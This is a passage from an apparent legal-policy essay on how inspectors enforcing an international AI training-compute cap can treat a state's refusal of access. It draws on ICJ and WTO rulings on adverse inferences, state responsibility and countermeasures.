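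### Why a refusal does not prove a violation

Refusing a check that would expose no trade secrets is much stronger evidence of a violation than refusing a visit, because a company that has obeyed every limit may still refuse a visit to protect its secrets. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 data centres have exceeded the cap, and the operators of 45 of them refuse a first request for a visit. The operators of 285 of the 950 compliant centres also refuse, because they fear for their code, so only 45 of the 330 refusals, or about 14 per cent, conceal a violation. The inspectors then offer a check that would expose no code. If the 45 violators still refuse but the operators of only 19 compliant centres do, the share rises to about 70 per cent.

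International courts also distinguish a failure to cooperate from the underlying violation. In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had failed to cooperate fully with the UN tribunal that tried individuals for crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The Court still held that Serbia had not committed genocide.

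### Canada's refusal to disclose a loan

The fullest ruling on withheld evidence comes from a trade dispute, *Canada – Aircraft*. Brazil complained that Canada was illegally subsidising exports of regional jets. One deal it challenged was a sale by the manufacturer Bombardier to an American airline, Atlantic Southeast Airlines, with financing from Canada's Export Development Corporation. Brazil had to show that the financing was better than the market offered, but Canada held the details of the terms, and Brazil had little more than the airline's filings with American regulators.

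Canada refused to give the details to Brazil, and then to the WTO panel hearing the case. It argued that it didn't have to answer until Brazil had made a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to win if Canada didn't rebut it. It also argued that the panel's rules didn't adequately protect confidential business information.

In the WTO's *Canada* (1999), the Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, rejected both of Canada's reasons for withholding information. WTO rules provide that a member "should respond promptly and fully" to a panel's request for information, and the Appellate Body read "should" as imposing a duty, because otherwise a government could control the fact-finding in its own case. Only the panel could decide whether Canada's opponent had made a prima facie case. On confidentiality, Canada had proposed the rules itself, the panel had made only one change to them,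 and Canada had joined Brazil in asking for the same rules on appeal.

Brazil wanted the panel to draw an adverse inference, a conclusion against a party because it withheld evidence it could have supplied. The Appellate Body held that panels have this power even where no rule mentions it. It added that such an inference must follow reasonably from all the facts, including the refusal, and is not a "punishment" for withholding information.

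Even so, the panel did not draw the inference against Canada because it thought Brazil had offered too little evidence of below-market terms. The Appellate Body's members wrote that they "might well have concluded" otherwise if the decision had been theirs, but they found no legal error or abuse of discretion in the panel's choice. They left the claim unproven and told Brazil it could bring another case.

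Brazil had warned that this outcome would give uncooperative governments a "simple and foolproof roadmap" for avoiding liability. The worry is reasonable, because Canada broke its duty to answer and still won on the issue. But Brazil waited until the appeal to argue that the airline's 16.5-year financing exceeded the ten-year maximum in an international arrangement on export credits, and the Appellate Body would not consider an argument that Brazil had not put to the panel. An inspectorate that wants to rely on a refusal should also gather whatever outside evidence it can, such as records of electricity purchases and chip deliveries.

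### Secret naval orders and blacked-out minutes

The International Court of Justice was also cautious about inferences in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). Britain could not prove directly that Albania knew about the mines because Albania controlled the coast, so the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact". But it did not make Albania disprove the charge, and it required inferences that left no room for reasonable doubt. It relied heavily on experts, who estimated that the minelayers had needed at least two hours in waters that Albania watched closely. The experts also ran a test on a moonless night, in which observers at a lookout point saw and heard a blacked-out boat sail past.

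Britain withheld evidence in the same case. Albania claimed the British warships had come partly to spy on its defences, and the Court asked for their orders. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses declined to answer questions about them. The Court drew no conclusion against Britain, because it could judge the voyage from what the ships had done. They had not opened fire, for example, even after two of them struck mines. The Court was arguably generous, since it also mentioned Britain's own description of the orders it had withheld.

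The Court was stricter about how Britain had collected other evidence. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, arguing that the evidence might otherwise disappear. The Court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, although it treated Albania's failures as extenuating. A government that sent agents into F's data centre to copy the records would face the same objection, even if A had no right to withhold them.

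In the Bosnian case, Serbia blacked out passages in the records of its Supreme Defence Council, citing military secrecy and national security. Bosnia asked the Court to order unedited copies, hoping they would show how closely Belgrade had directed the Bosnian Serbs, and argued that Serbia's refusal should shift the burden of proof. The International Court of Justice (2007) declined to order the copies, noting that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the UN tribunal. The Court wrote that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that it could draw its own conclusions, but it drew none from the refusal. It also required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges as grave as genocide.

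Al-Khasawneh (2007), the Court's vice-president, dissented in *Application of Genocide Convention* and called the majority's reason for not ordering the documents "worse than its failure to act". He pointed out that the Court's statute requires it to take formal note of a refusal, but the majority had noted only Bosnia's suggestion. He thought the refusal should have shifted the burden of proof or at least let the Court draw inferences more freely. His criticism is persuasive, because having many documents from other sources does not help much if the missing ones bear on the central question of who gave the orders.

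### When an inference is fair

These cases suggest that an adverse inference is fair if the inspectors' request is relevant to compliance and the state controls the evidence, has offered no adequate substitute, and has no good explanation for refusing. No court has adopted exactly this list, but an American–Mexican claims commission, which the Appellate Body cited, said it could take account of an "unexplained" failure to produce evidence.

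A might argue that it does not control F's computing records. That argument is weak if the records exist, because A promised access to them and can compel F to hand them over. It is stronger if F never kept the records and A had no duty to make F keep them.

A sincere secrecy claim can help explain a refusal, even if the claim is legally invalid. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention stops A from using its trade-secrets law to justify refusing inspectors, but A can still cite that law to explain why it refused. If A's officials honestly believed that they had to protect F's code, it would be unfair to infer that they were hiding an illegal training run. A would still be in breach of its access duty.

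A's explanation covers only the code, not a refusal to let inspectors count chips. To test whether A is sincere, the inspectorate can look for the same signs of pretext it would look for in a security claim, and check whether A has protected other companies in the same way.

A's good faith is also little evidence of F's. A's officials may be sincerely obeying a court order while F, which asked for the order, conceals a run above the cap. The inspectorate should therefore examine F's conduct separately, including whether F rejected a check that would have kept its code secret.

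### What A owes after the breach

A must still grant access after breaching the agreement, because Article 29 of the Articles on State Responsibility, reproduced in the United Nations' *Article 29. Continued duty of performance*, preserves the duty to perform. A remains in breach until it does so. It also has a duty to stop a continuing wrong, known as cessation, so it must get the injunction lifted and let the inspectors in. Where circumstances require, A must also give assurances that the breach will not recur, perhaps by changing the law under which F got its injunction.

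A must also make full reparation for any injury. Under the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), this can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation, or giving satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement or apology. None of these works very well for a missed inspection. If F has deleted its logs in the meantime, A cannot restore them. Compensation covers losses that can be valued in money, and those may be small. Twelve inspectors who waited 20 days at a cost of $1,500 each per day would cost $360,000, which F's data centre would earn in under two hours at the revenue assumed earlier. Compensation would not repair the main injury, which is that other governments do not know what F did.

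### Suspension and countermeasures

The other parties may also suspend or end the agreement under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* if the breach is material. A breach is material if A has repudiated the treaty or violated a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose". The duty to give inspectors access is probably such a provision in an agreement that depends on inspection, though delaying a visit by a day might not be a material breach.

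If the treaty is between A and one other state, that state could suspend all or part of it. If there are more parties, the others can suspend the treaty by unanimous agreement, and a state specially affected by the breach can suspend it between itself and A. Any other party can suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position. That rule suits arms control, where each state accepts limits because the others do. It is dangerous for AI, because a government that suspended the cap could start the training the agreement was meant to prevent. Suspending A's right to inspect would do less damage.

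An injured state may also take countermeasures, which are temporary breaches of its obligations to A that A's earlier breach makes lawful. It may use them only to induce A to comply. It must first call on A to perform, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to preserve its rights. For example, State C might withhold advanced chips that it had promised A under a trade treaty until A admitted the inspectors. If no treaty required C to supply the chips, it could stop selling them without needing a legal excuse.

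C could not respond by exceeding the training cap itself. Countermeasures may affect only obligations owed to the state in breach, and C owes every party a duty to observe the cap. Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury. According to the commentary in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, a state whose countermeasures are disproportionate can itself become responsible. C would also run that risk if it acted on its own view that A was in breach, because that view could turn out to be wrong.

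### Who decides without a court

The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if they have consented, and an AI agreement might not provide for any court. The International Law Commission debated whether countermeasures should come with compulsory dispute settlement. According to a UN meeting record, one member objected to a report that had called compulsory settlement "hardly realistic" and warned that states could use countermeasures to punish their rivals. The final Articles do not require states to go to court before taking countermeasures.

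The decision would then probably fall to a council of governments, like the IAEA board that voted to report Iran. A's competitors on the council might declare without enough evidence that F is hiding a dangerous model, because the accusation would justify restrictions on A's technology industry. The council might also fail to declare a real violation if A's allies block the finding or members fear that A will leave the agreement. If the council decided by consensus and A had a seat, A could veto any finding against itself.

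Drafters could reduce both risks by letting the inspectorate's technical staff publish their factual findings before the council votes. The agreement could also define three findings: that a party denied access, that the inspectorate cannot verify compliance, and that a party exceeded a limit. A council that could choose only between "compliant" and "in violation" would have to exaggerate its evidence or ignore the refusal. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement already contains something like the second finding. It lets the agency's board report a state when inspectors cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, even if nobody has proved a diversion.

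### What the inspectorate can report about State A

Once the 72 hours have passed, the inspectorate can report that it requested access to F's data centre, that F refused, that a court barred officials from helping, and that no inspector got in. It can conclude that A has not provided the access it owed and that the injunction does not excuse this failure. It can also report that it cannot verify F's compliance.

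The inspectorate may add to its report what it knows from outside the building. With 100,000 chips working at the rate assumed earlier, F could reach a cap of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. That shows that F was able to exceed the cap, but not that it used the chips for training, so the inspectorate should not report that F exceeded the cap.

Over the following two weeks, the inspectorate offers to count the chips and read the electricity meters with every screen turned off, and A refuses. The inspectorate then offers a supervised reading of the code on F's premises, followed by the yes-or-no check on an isolated computer. A refuses both and sends the same letter about trade secrets.

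The inspectorate should now list each offer, what it would have exposed and the reason A gave. It can also say that trade secrecy does not explain A's refusal of the meter readings or the isolated check, and that A has offered nothing else. All four conditions for an adverse inference are then met, so the inspectorate can fairly conclude that the records would probably not have supported a claim that F complied.

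Whether the inspectorate can go further depends on its other evidence. If the grid operator's data showed 40 days of the steady demand typical of a large training run, and a former engineer had described such a run, A's refusals could reasonably lead the inspectorate to find that F exceeded the cap. Without such evidence, it would be in Brazil's position, with strong reason for suspicion but little to show what the missing file contained.

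A could still rebut the inference by letting the inspectors into the building. The inspectors would then have to determine whether F had altered its records while they waited. They could do that only if someone outside F, such as a cloud provider, had kept a copy.
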